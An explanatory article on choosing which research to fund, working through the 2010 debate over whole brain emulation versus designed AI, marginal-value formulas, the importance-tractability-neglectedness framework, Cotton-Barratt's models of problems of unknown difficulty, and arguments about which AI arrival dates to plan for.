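# Choosing what research to fund next: the likeliest route to a good outcome and the highest return on extra effort

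## What is the difference between the likeliest route and the best next investment?

Governments, foundations and private donors often fund research in the hope of some distant good, such as a cure for a disease or a safe way through a dangerous period of technical change. Usually more than one technology might get there. A route is a technology, or a sequence of technologies, by which the world could reach a given outcome, good or bad. Which route is most likely to end well is a different question from where the next grant would do the most good. More money may do little for a very promising route, because enough people already work on it or because nobody knows how to help it along, but it may do a great deal for a much less promising one.

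The marginal value of a project is the change in expected value that one more unit of money or work would produce, given what others will do anyway. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Marginal value can be low even when total value is enormous. For example, clean water is worth more to a household than almost anything else it uses, but one more litre is worth very little if the household has a working tap.

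People who study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, have argued about this distinction since 2010 in connection with two rival technologies, whole brain emulation and designed AI. An emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular scanned brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Making one would take very fine scans, good models of how brain cells behave, and a computer fast enough to run the result. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a roadmap for the technology at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that emulations could replace human labour in almost every kind of work, and that their owners could copy them cheaply because they would be software. Designed AI is artificial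 intelligence that engineers build without copying a brain, and it includes today's language models.

### The exchange of 2010

On 1 March 2010, a pseudonymous contributor to an online discussion proposed that people worried about AI should work on emulation first. The usual advice in those circles was to fund research on "Friendly AI", meaning how to design an AI whose aims would be reliably good for humanity. The contributor thought emulation would be easier and less dangerous, since it would start from human minds.

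Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), accepted much of this. Staff at his institute and at the Future of Humanity Institute agreed, he reported, that it would probably be better for emulations to arrive before designed AI, although he warned that further analysis might easily overturn the judgement. What he doubted was the step from there to the conclusion that speeding up emulation was the best marginal project for reducing existential risk. He gave three reasons:

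- Some preparations may need a very early start, since the theory behind safe AI may be impossible to rush, or institutions to govern emulations may need decades to build up political influence.
- Scanning and neuroscience may enable powerful AI well before anyone completes an emulation, in which case money for scanning would mostly bring AI forward and make it more neuromorphic (borrowing principles from the brain without copying any one brain).
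- A transition that people can see coming will draw in many who have only weak reasons to prepare for it, so far-sighted donors may get higher returns by working on whatever would arrive with little warning.

All three are compatible with the view that the world would be safer if emulation came first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* has since discussed the worry about scanning at greater length. Its argument rests on the claim that researchers will almost certainly learn to emulate parts or aspects of a brain long before they can emulate a whole one.

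Another participant complained that Shulman had only listed open uncertainties, any of which might push the decision either way. The complaint is partly fair, because Shulman had not shown that money for emulation was badly spent. He replied that he had not tried to. He wanted to separate the claim that a technology is the most likely route to survival from the claim that it is the best marginal use of effort, and to leave the estimates for a proper paper. Even without those estimates, an argument for one claim is not automatically an argument for the other.

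Another commenter also liked emulation but told the proposer to compare what extra effort would achieve in each field. Quite a few people already worked on emulation, while very few worked on Friendly AI. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue, had money from Switzerland, Spain and IBM, and the commenter guessed that its budget was perhaps ten times that of the whole Friendly AI field. The commenter argued that the next dollar should therefore go to Friendly AI unless emulation offered ten times the benefit.

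Others in the discussion found a gap in this argument. The size of a field's budget matters only through diminishing returns, when each further dollar buys less than the one before. If neither field had yet reached that stage, their budgets had no bearing on where the next dollar would do more. The commenter's rule of ten for ten holds if every doubling of a field's budget buys the same share of its potential benefit. That pattern is common, but it is an assumption, and it fails for a small field that cannot yet afford its first proper experiment. One reply also pointed out that hardly any of the money for emulation went to studies of safety or policy, so a donor who cared about those would have found them about as poorly funded in emulation as in AI.

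### Two routes and two grants

Invented numbers make the distinction easier to see. Suppose that only two routes exist, A and B, that one of them must come first, and that the route that comes first settles whether things go well or badly. Each route then has two probabilities attached to it. Its chance of coming first is the probability that somebody completes it before its rival. Its conditional odds are the chance of a good outcome if it does come first. (These "odds" are an ordinary probability and not a betting ratio.)

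Suppose A has a 0.9 chance of coming first, and a 0.5 chance of a good outcome if it does. B has a 0.1 chance of coming first, and a 0.8 chance of a good outcome if it does. The probability that A comes first and the outcome is good is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. For B it is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The total chance of a good outcome is 0.53, and about 85 per cent of that comes from A.

"The likeliest route to a good outcome" has two correct readings. It can mean the technology the world should hope for, which is B, because the chance of a good outcome is 0.8 if B comes first and 0.5 if A does. It can also mean the way a good outcome, if there is one, will probably have come about. That is A, which contributes 0.45 to the chance of a good outcome, compared with 0.08 for B. The route that fits the second reading isn't always the one likeliest to come first. If the chance of a good outcome given A were 0.05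 instead of 0.5, A would still almost certainly come first, but it would contribute only 0.045, less than B's 0.08.

Some of the quarrel in 2010 came from this ambiguity, since the proposer and a sceptic in the same discussion held compatible views about different probabilities. The proposer was considering the odds of a good outcome if emulation came first. The sceptic was considering the chance that it would come first, and called money for emulation wasted because designed AI would arrive long before it regardless of spending.

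A donor can't decide what to fund from either reading. Suppose, using the original numbers, that two grants of equal size are on offer. One pays for safety work on A and raises the chance of a good outcome if A comes first from 0.50 to 0.51. Since A comes first nine times in ten, the overall chance of a good outcome rises by 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The other grant speeds up B and raises its chance of coming first from 0.10 to 0.11. A's chance of coming first falls by the same 0.01, so the overall chance of a good outcome rises by only 0.01 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.003. The safety work on A therefore adds three times as much to the overall chance, even though a good outcome is more likely if B comes first.

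The same arithmetic covers two further grants that a donor might consider.

| What the grant does | Calculation | Change in the chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Raises A's conditional odds by 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.01 | +0.009 |
| Raises B's chance of coming first by 0.01 | 0.01 × (0.8 − 0.5) | +0.003 |
| Raises B's conditional odds by 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.01 | +0.001 |
| Raises A's chance of coming first by 0.01 | 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.8) | −0.003 |

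A is the likeliest route to a good outcome, but the bottom row shows that a donor who paid to speed it up for that reason would make a good outcome less likely. Most good outcomes run through A only because it will probably come first anyway.

The ranking of the grants assumes that each raises its target probability by 0.01, but equal sums may not produce equal increases. If the grant for B raised its chance of coming first by 0.04, the gain would be 0.012 and B would win; the two grants tie at 0.03. B would also win if safety work on A were so hard that the same money raised the chance of a good outcome if A comes first by only 0.002, for a gain of 0.0018. Side effects matter too, as in Shulman's worry about brain scanning. If research on B raised B's chance by 0.01 but also sped up A, leaving less time to make it safe, the chance of a good outcome if A comes first might fall from 0.5 to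 0.495. The overall chance of a good outcome would then fall by about 0.0015, so the grant would do net harm even though B is the better route.

A low chance of coming first is a weaker objection to funding a technology than the sceptic of 2010 supposed. Shulman argued that without very high confidence the question of marginal impact stays open, and asked him whether he would really put more than 90 per cent on designed AI arriving first, given how hard it is to foresee basic advances in the field. The sceptic said he would. In the example, raising B's chance of coming first by 0.01 adds 0.003 whether B starts at 0.1 or at 0.5. But a low starting chance reduces the value of making B safer, which is why the value in the third row of the table is so small. It probably also raises the price, because a hundredth of probability is likely to cost far more for a technology decades behind its rival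 than for one level with it. The sceptic's best argument was about price, since he thought emulation would come too late even with more funding, but that claim about what money can do needs its own evidence.

### What would have happened anyway

Each gain in the table is the difference between what would happen with the grant and what would happen without it (the counterfactual). Donors easily get this wrong because they can see the work they paid for but not what would have taken its place. If there were a two-thirds chance that another funder would have paid for the same safety work on A, the expected gain from that grant would fall from 0.009 to 0.003, level with the grant for B. It would fall by less if the other funder then spent the freed money on something equally useful. Shulman made a similar point about advance warning. The more visible a danger is, the more likely somebody else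 is to deal with it, and the less a particular donor adds.

A probability of 0.5 can also hide how much room there is to change the outcome. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses the chance that a civilisation which survives goes on to flourish. One person might believe that about half of all civilisations in our position would flourish, depending on what people in each one do. Another might believe that either nearly all or nearly none would, and have no idea which. Both should put the chance at about 0.5. But on the second view the outcome looks largely settled already, and Forethought infers that work to improve it could be much less promising than the average would suggest. Similarly, conditional odds of 0.5 for route A do not show whether a safety grant would add 0.01 or almost nothing.

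Shulman made a similar distinction in a later exchange about emulation. He noted that some of the uncertainty concerns fixed facts about which algorithms are possible and how technologies depend on one another, and some concerns how much effort people will make and how well it will work. Grants cannot change the fixed facts, though research may uncover them. A single estimate of conditional odds can combine both kinds of uncertainty, and a donor who has only that estimate cannot separate them.

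A funder choosing between routes has to estimate how likely a good outcome is if a given route comes first, how likely that route is to come first, and what extra effort would change, given what others will do anyway. For emulation and designed AI, the first estimate requires judgements about minds that do not exist yet and the institutions that would control them. The second requires forecasts of several sciences at once. The third requires evidence about what research money achieves, which an expert on brains or computers may know very little about.

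## How is the value of additional effort worked out?

The grants in the example of routes A and B are cases of a general formula. Write pᵢ for route i's chance of coming first and qᵢ for its conditional odds. The total chance of a good outcome, V, is the sum over all routes:

V = Σ pᵢqᵢ

The pᵢ add up to 1, provided that the list has an entry for the possibility that nobody completes any of the technologies. Let e be the effort, in dollars or years of work, that goes into some project. By the product rule of calculus, a little more effort changes V at the rate

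dV/de = Σ (qᵢ dpᵢ/de + pᵢ dqᵢ/de), with Σ dpᵢ/de = 0

This rate is the project's leverage, or marginal value per unit of effort, if value means the chance of a good outcome.

The term dpᵢ/de is the change in route i's chance of coming first per unit of extra effort. It is weighted by qᵢ, the chance that route i ends well if it comes first, because making a route more likely to come first is worth only as much as that chance. The changes in pᵢ sum to zero across all routes because one route can gain only the probability that the others lose. The term dqᵢ/de is the change in qᵢ per unit of extra effort. It is weighted by pᵢ because making a route safer helps only if that route comes first.

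The grant that sped up B gave 0.8 × 0.01 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.003, and the grant for safety work on A gave 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. A grant can also change several terms at once. Shulman, for example, worries that money for brain scanning would make designed AI arrive sooner.

With more than two routes, the value of raising one route's chance of coming first depends on which rival's chance falls. Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of coming first, B has 0.1, and a third technology, C, has 0.3 but conditional odds of only 0.1. Raising B's chance by 0.01 adds 0.003 to V if only A's chance falls, and 0.007 if only C's does. If both fall in proportion to their size, the gain is about 0.004.

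The formula is exact only for very small changes. In the original example, a huge programme might raise B's chance of coming first from 0.1 to 0.5 and its conditional odds from 0.8 to 0.9. V would then rise from 0.53 to 0.70, a gain of 0.17, but the formula applied to the starting figures gives only 0.13. It leaves out the product of the two changes, 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Making B safer is worth more if B is likelier to come first, so if two donors each value their own half of such a programme at today's figures, their estimates will add up to less than the whole is worth.

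A donor still has to estimate dpᵢ/de and dqᵢ/de, which depend on what the work achieves. People who compare causes usually do this by breaking the problem into parts.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The best-known way to work out the value of additional effort uses three factors. According to the reference entry *ITN framework* (2022), Holden Karnofsky developed this method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the factors into ratios in late 2014. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours adopted his version and explains it in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The figures in the right-hand column below are invented.

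| Factor | Ratio | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved | $100 million for each percentage point |
| Tractability | percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources | 0.05 points for each 1 per cent increase |
| Neglectedness | percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars | 1 per cent for each $200,000 |
| Product | good done ÷ extra dollars | $25 for each dollar |

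Multiplying the three ratios cancels "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", because each is on the bottom of one ratio and the top of the next. This leaves good done per extra dollar. The neglectedness figure is for a field that has $20 million, where an extra $200,000 is a 1 per cent increase.

Splitting the value into three ratios makes the answer more accurate only if people can estimate the ratios better than they can estimate the product directly.

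*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) expresses the same idea in calculus, which makes it easy to combine with the formula for V. It defines importance as the change in the expected value of the world per unit of progress. If progress means a higher qᵢ, its importance is pᵢ. In the two-route example, importance is 0.9 for making A safer and 0.1 for making B safer. Moving probability from A to B has an importance of 0.3, the difference between their conditional odds. Tractability and neglectedness then determine the slope, which is how much progress another dollar buys.

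80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale where two points represent a factor of ten, so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying ratios. Suppose that solving a problem would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point (14 points), that 100 people work on it (8 points), and that doubling their number would solve 1 per cent of it (4 points). The total is 26. Doubling the staff would reduce the risk by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point), so each of the 100 new people would reduce it by about a hundredth of a basis point.

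These scores are rough, and 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or less between two problems as a close call. It is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap reaches four points, a factor of 100. Its scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large, partly because a very high score may be the result of a mistake.

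In *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017), the organisation replaced a qualitative score for tractability with the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. A doubling is easier to picture than a 1 per cent increase, but it is so large that the first dollar added normally does more than the last.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Estimating tractability is hardest when nobody has solved a similar problem before. Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) includes two examples whose costs nobody knows even roughly: an economical fusion reactor and a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, an old unsolved problem about prime numbers. He assumes that each problem has a fixed but unknown cost, D, and that spending achieves nothing until it reaches D, when the problem is completely solved. He counts people as very uncertain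 if they would give no tenfold range, such as $10 million to $100 million, more than about a 30 per cent chance of containing D.

A simple way to represent such uncertainty is a log-uniform distribution, which gives every tenfold range the same probability. D is then as likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million as between $1 billion and $10 billion. If D lies somewhere between a and b, the chance that x dollars will be enough is the share of the logarithmic range that x has covered:

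chance of success by x = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

The slope of this curve is the chance that one more dollar succeeds after x dollars:

chance per extra dollar = 1 / (x ln(b/a))

If a = $1 million, b = $10 billion and x = $50 million, the range from a to b contains four factors of ten, each with a probability of 25 per cent, and ln(b/a) is about 9.2. An extra $1 million therefore raises the chance of success by about 1/(50 × 9.2), or 0.2 percentage points.

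That is the chance before any work has begun. If $50 million has already been spent without solving the problem, a donor also knows that D is more than $50 million. Before the work began, there was a 42 per cent chance that $50 million would be enough. Ruling that out makes every remaining possibility more likely, so Cotton-Barratt replaces ln(b/a) with ln(b/x). The extra $1 million then has about a 0.38 per cent chance of solving the problem.

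| Spent so far | Chance that the next $1 million succeeds, judged before any work | Same chance, judged after all spending so far has failed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.22 points | 0.38 points |
| $500 million | 0.022 points | 0.067 points |
| $5 billion | 0.0022 points | 0.029 points |

Neglectedness matters here because x is in the denominator. Each 1 per cent increase in total spending is the same distance on a logarithmic scale, so, judged in advance, it adds the same chance of success. That increase costs $500,000 in a field that has received $50 million and $50 million in a field that has received $5 billion.

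The right-hand column falls more slowly because the model assumes that $10 billion is certain to be enough. The figures are too high if the problem might be impossible. For example, if there was initially a 50% chance that no amount of money would solve it, the chance after spending $50 million without success is 0.14 points instead of 0.38.

A mistake about the upper limit, b, matters much less than a mistake about past spending, because the formula uses only the logarithm of b. If b, the hardest quantity to guess, were $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, the chance after $50 million of failure would be 0.20 percentage points instead of 0.38, so a hundredfold error roughly halves the answer. In a second essay, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt infers that tractability may matter less than the other two factors, unless the problem is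 probably impossible or clearly out of reach for now.

Coefficient Giving also gives tractability less weight than it used to, but for a different reason. In *Strategic Cause Selection*, its current account of its criteria, it says it now puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago. It found tractability hard to judge over the medium term, because a cause that looks hopeless in year two may look promising by year five. It cites its early support for the campaign to build more housing in American cities, which later won major reforms in New York and California.

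Strictly, when three ratios are multiplied together, none can be given more weight than the others, because a tenfold increase in any of them raises the product tenfold. But if estimates of tractability are mostly noise, it makes sense to pull them towards the average, and importance then has more influence on the ranking.

Cotton-Barratt also describes cases that the log-uniform model does not fit. If part of the job is routine and certain to cost $1 billion, the first few million dollars cannot finish it. If a slow but reliable method would cost $100 billion, a large share of the probability belongs at that figure. The model also gives the next dollar a small chance of success, although another $100 for fusion will clearly not produce a working reactor today. He considers this last fault less serious than it looks, because early money can still make a later success come sooner.

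### From single problems to whole fields

A grant for neuroscience or computing supports work on many problems at once. In another essay in the series, Cotton-Barratt argues that progress across a field of varied problems also tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested in it. Researchers first solve the valuable problems that need few resources, and later discoveries need more. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed such a law in 1978 after observing that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially.

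A donor can use the law to estimate the value of additional effort from a field's record. Cotton-Barratt supposes that investment in medical research grows by 3 per cent a year and that healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3 per cent increase in total resources then corresponds to an extra 0.6 months of healthy life, so a doubling, which takes about 23 such increases, would add about 14 months. This estimate is generous because it credits research with the whole gain in healthy life. He also expects returns to be above the logarithmic curve at the start of a field's life and below it near the end.

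A large grant moves a field along its curve of diminishing returns, so the grant's last dollar achieves less than its first. Before Coefficient Giving launched its Lead Exposure Action Fund in 2024, philanthropists spent only about $10–15 million a year on lead poisoning, and the fund spent $42 million in its first year. If returns were logarithmic and the fund's spending came on top of what others gave, the last of those dollars achieved about a fifth to a quarter as much as the first. The programme may still have been excellent, but the effect of its first dollar overstates what the average dollar achieved.

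*Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy tended to assume logarithmic returns by default, but in 2021 used a curve on which returns diminish more slowly for GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on global health. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/x, where x is the amount spent. On the GiveWell curve, it is proportional to 1/x^0.375. If one field has 100 times the money of another that is otherwise equal, an extra dollar in the richer field does a hundredth as much under logarithmic returns and nearly a fifth as much on the GiveWell curve. A tenfold advantage in importance would therefore be enough to favour the richer field only on the GiveWell curve.

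### Thresholds and increasing returns

Sometimes extra resources become more valuable as others contribute. Indra Gesink, in *Replace Neglectedness* (2023), imagines several equally worthwhile protests. If people always join the smallest one, they will spread themselves so thinly that no protest grows large enough to have any effect. Research can work the same way. If a decisive experiment needs a $5 million instrument and the field has raised $3 million, another $1 million buys nothing unless somebody supplies the final $1 million, which makes the experiment possible.

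Cotton-Barratt's derivation of the logarithmic formula already assumes a threshold, so thresholds alone do not refute the formula. He assumes that each problem yields nothing until spending reaches D and everything once it does. The expected returns are smooth only because nobody knows where D lies. Gesink's objection applies when people know roughly where the threshold is, as with an instrument that has a known price. A donor should then find out whether the rest of the money is likely to come, and judging by neglectedness could easily lead to the wrong choice.

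MacAskill and colleagues describe a different difficulty with steady returns, where every dollar buys the same amount of progress. If a field's budget doubles, the field counts as half as neglected and twice as tractable, even though the problem is no easier. The product of the two is still right. The researchers suggest comparing progress from the next unit of work with the average over the whole job. The result is the same at every budget if returns are steady, and falls as the budget grows if they diminish.

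80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase when a problem has received very few resources. It thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations than across problem areas. That seems a reasonable guess for mature sciences, but a less reliable one for a small field whose main need is one expensive machine.

### One fact counted twice

Many people use the three factors as a checklist instead of as ratios, and can then count the same observation more than once. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours describes how this happens in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* (2016). A neglected problem may also score well on importance, because it remains serious while nobody is dealing with it, and on tractability, because nobody has yet tried the most promising approaches. Most of the case for working on it then comes from its neglect.

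Wiblin's remedy is to judge each factor while holding the others fixed. An assessor can ask how tractable a problem would be if nobody were working on it, or how it compares with other equally neglected problems. The ratios do this automatically if tractability is defined as progress per percentage increase in resources. If it is defined as progress per extra dollar, it already reflects how crowded the field is. Suppose an extra dollar would do equal good in two fields, one with $10 million and the other with $1 billion. Multiplying tractability per dollar by neglectedness would wrongly make the smaller field look 100 times better.

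### Rating problems instead of projects

The framework usually rates problems, although donors fund projects. In *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation methodology* (2019), Michael Plant describes the usual method as comparing problems first and then looking for good projects within the most promising ones. He quotes an account of the framework with the caveat that excellent projects may exist outside the top-ranked causes and that many projects inside them are not very effective.

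How a problem is defined can also change its score. *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation) gives the example of a plan to vaccinate 100 people. Suppose an advocate redefines the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone, whom nobody can reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold, and the field looks as neglected as before. Under a common rule of thumb, most problems differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100, so the advocate cuts tractability by only that much. The plan now looks ten times better, although the money would still vaccinate the same 100 people.

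The rule has some basis in logarithmic returns. A problem with a tenth of normal tractability needs ten doublings of resources, a roughly thousandfold increase, to make the progress that a normal problem makes with one doubling. Few solvable problems seem that hard. But the rule can't be relied on when no available project could affect most of a broadly defined problem. *ITN 201* recommends counting only the part of the problem that the proposed work could affect.

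A related mistake is to define a field one way when estimating its importance and another way when estimating its neglectedness. An advocate of better institutional decision-making might count the benefits of wiser governments and companies, but count only the few people who use that phrase to describe their work. Many others already try to make institutions wiser, so the field is far more crowded than the advocate estimates.

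It was also hard to decide which spending to count in the 2010 comparison of budgets. Spending on brain simulation mattered to a donor who wanted to buy scanners, but hardly mattered to one who wanted to study how to govern emulations.

Inventing something and expanding it also call for different measures of importance. Wiblin's example is GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. While it was still developing and testing the method, its importance depended on how many people might eventually benefit, which was one to two billion. Once most development experts knew the arguments for cash transfers, its importance depended on how poor the next recipients were. A research grant is often closer to the first case, but only while it might still reveal something new.

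*ITN 201* recommends the framework for quick comparisons of similar, narrow and well-defined problems, such as malaria and diabetes. In other cases, it is often better to estimate what a particular project would do and cost. That advice fits the choice between routes, since the formula for V depends on how a particular grant changes each pᵢ and qᵢ. An overall score for "emulation" or "AI safety" does not measure those changes.

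### How other funders react

Cotton-Barratt's second essay also covers what other people's money does to the value of a grant. He starts from the assumption that other funders will spend the same amounts whatever the donor does, until somebody solves the problem. If others will be spending R dollars a year when the solution arrives, an extra dollar now brings it forward by 1/R years. If a year's use of the solution is worth B, the dollar gains B/R. Averaging over the possible dates, and assuming that funding grows steadily, gives a rough formula:

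value per dollar = pB / (R₀ ln(y/z))

Here R₀ is current annual spending, z is total spending to date, and p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt set R₀ at $5 billion a year, B at $1,000 billion a year, and the chance of success at 50 per cent by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. The result was about $22 of benefit for every dollar. He meant the inputs as illustrations and thought the model's simplifications would usually cause an error of no more than a factor of two or three.

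But other funders may well react to a grant. Cotton-Barratt expected little change in the very short term. After that, a grant might attract money by showing that a field was worthwhile, or drive it away by using up the best opportunities. In the long run, he thought it plausible that grants would displace other funding, but he had no data and hoped to find some.

When a grant displaces other funders' money, the loss depends on where that money goes. Suppose a dollar does 10 units of good in this field and 4 in the other funders' next-best use. If a $1 grant leads them to move 50 cents to that use, the field gains 5 units and the other use gains 2, for a total of 7 instead of 10. If the grant attracts 50 cents from that use, the field gains 15 units and the other use loses 2, for a total of 13. Attracting money helps only when the money would otherwise have done less good, and a grant that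 draws funds away from something more valuable could do net harm.

Coefficient Giving tries to attract other funders. It makes multi-year commitments when it launches a fund, partly to show that it is serious, and says these can bring more money into a neglected field. It also reviews its funds periodically, because a promising cause may become crowded.

The value of extra money also depends on future funding. Suppose others now spend $10 million a year on a problem but will be spending $1 billion a year when they solve it. On Cotton-Barratt's assumptions, an extra $1 million would bring the solution forward by about nine hours, the time the field will by then take to spend that amount. A donor who looked only at today's budget would expect about five weeks. Cotton-Barratt's calculation treats early and late money as interchangeable, which they are not for the slow preparations Shulman had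 in mind.

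## When does going by probability alone mislead?

A donor rarely knows when a technology will arrive, or how much work other people will have done on it by then. Planning only for the most likely future can be a mistake, because extra work may do much more good in a less likely one. Suppose a danger will come early with probability 0.2 or late with probability 0.8. A unit of work aimed at the early case does 5 units of good if the danger comes early, a unit aimed at the late case does 1 unit of good if it comes late, and neither does any good otherwise. Their expected values are 0.2 × 5 = 1 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so work on the early case is worth a quarter more. Because the late case is four times as likely, work on the early case has the higher expected value whenever it would do more than four times as much good.

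### Early starts and short warning

Two points Shulman made in 2010 about leverage in different scenarios support opposite conclusions. The first, that some preparations need a very early start, favours scenarios that leave enough time for them. For example, an institution to govern emulations might take 20 years to build, and the work would be wasted if emulations arrived in 10.

A slow project loses value in proportion to the chance that it finishes too late, but the loss can be modest. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gives the example of a book he expects to take about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance that AI transforms the world within those five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have.

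Starting early has another drawback: people see distant dangers less clearly. Toby Ord called this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone who spends ten years on a particular risk may find that it was the wrong risk, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

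Ord made exceptions for work that changes a field's direction, builds lasting skills or influence, or brings in more people. An hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He also made an exception for work with many steps that people must complete in order, which he called serial depth. Shulman's example of a safety theory that nobody can rush falls under this exception, but it was the one Ord was least sure of, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. Shulman's other example, political influence, is a stronger example because it takes a long time to build and people can use it against whichever danger turns out to matter.

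Shulman's point about warning favours work on sudden transitions instead. Suppose a transition that everyone can see coming has a probability of 0.8 and will attract 100 units of work from other people, while one with little warning has a probability of 0.2 and will attract 5 units. If returns are logarithmic and the two problems are otherwise alike, the value of one more unit is proportional to 0.8/100 = 0.008 for the first and 0.2/5 = 0.04 for the second. Extra work on the less likely transition is therefore worth five times as much. But a transition that surprises everyone else is also hard for the donor to foresee. If that made work on it only a fifth as useful, the advantage would disappear.

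Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, combined these considerations in a model of AI safety. He compared work on AI that arrives within 20 years (S, for soon) with work on AI that arrives in the 50 years after that (L, for later):

value of S work / value of L work = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work people will have done on it by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to guess the three ratios. The median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. By these guesses, early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as later arrival, but work on it was about three times as valuable, mainly because the early scenario would receive only a tenth as much total work.

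He also tried a second model, in which work attracts more work. In this model, a 1 per cent increase in the work done so far leads to a 1 per cent increase at every later date, so the value of extra work depends on how much each problem has already received. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the early one. The ratio became 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which made work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one.

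Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. Even in the first model, the answer depends heavily on whose guesses are used. The lowest guess for each ratio gives 0.12 and the highest gives 153. The exercise is a good argument against dismissing a scenario for being unlikely, but it can't establish which scenario should get the next dollar of funding.

### Should work on AI assume an early arrival?

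People who work on AI safety were still arguing about this in 2026, over much shorter periods. Ord objects to planning for any single date. He cites a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known advocate of early dates, in which AI has only a 35 per cent chance of transforming the world during the likeliest US presidential term. Anyone who planned for that term alone would probably be planning for the wrong one.

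Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* (2026) lists reasons for giving extra weight to the possibility that AI arrives early. If it does, fewer people will have had time to contribute, and the world will look more like today's. It is also easier to switch from a short plan to a long one than the other way round. But many people in the field are junior and will have more influence later, and some international agreements may take many years. Delaney finds the case for early dates a bit stronger and suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one gives AI a 30 per cent chance of having arrived.

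Two of Delaney's other arguments depend on how dangerous AI is. Extra work usually makes the most difference when the outcome is in doubt. On a logistic curve, a common S-shaped model of success, the gain from a little more work is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the current chance of success. An optimist might put q at 0.5 if AI comes early and 0.95 if it comes late. q(1 − q) is then 0.25 in the early case and 0.0475 in the late one, so work aimed at early arrival achieves about five times as much. A pessimist who put the two chances at 0.05 and 0.5 would find that work aimed at late arrival achieves about five times as much, so the two could agree about when AI will arrive and still prepare for opposite scenarios.

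Preventing a catastrophe is also worth more if the future it protects is better. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies this to scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Two Forethought researchers scored the value of the future in each scenario, assuming that AI does not seize control. One gave 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other gave 0.044 and 0.068. Their scores differ by a factor of four or five, but only the ratio between each researcher's own scores matters for comparing the scenarios. The 2035 score is 1.3 times the 2027 score for the first researcher and 1.5 times for the second. Before allowing for how likely each date is, cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is therefore worth as much as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

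The two researchers scored 2027 lower mainly because a few people might seize power in a sudden transition. They scored 2045 lower than 2035 mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, might have more influence by then. They also warned that they could easily have produced a different ranking if they had done the same exercise on another day.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would achieve enough extra in the early scenario to justify focusing on it. It is less convinced that funders should do the same, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well. For work on improving the future in other ways, it tentatively favours focusing on scenarios where arrival is more than ten years away, because it expects that a takeover would then be less likely to wipe out the gains.

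One reply to *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should still concentrate on preparing for AI to arrive early, partly because those scenarios are riskier and partly because work designed for them tends to remain useful if AI comes later. Ord agrees that governments and academics should prepare more for early arrival, but he suspects that specialists already do so heavily and may be neglecting slower projects. In 2009, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and almost all of that growth came too late to count in a three-year plan.

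### Convenient scenarios and plans that backfire

Someone who wants to justify a favourite project can nearly always describe a future in which it does enormous good, but each assumption they add makes that future less likely. If a project depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 0.5 chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is 0.125. To be the better bet, the project must then do more than eight times as much good as a rival that needs none of them. Ord similarly criticises officials who treat uncertainty as permission to believe in whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

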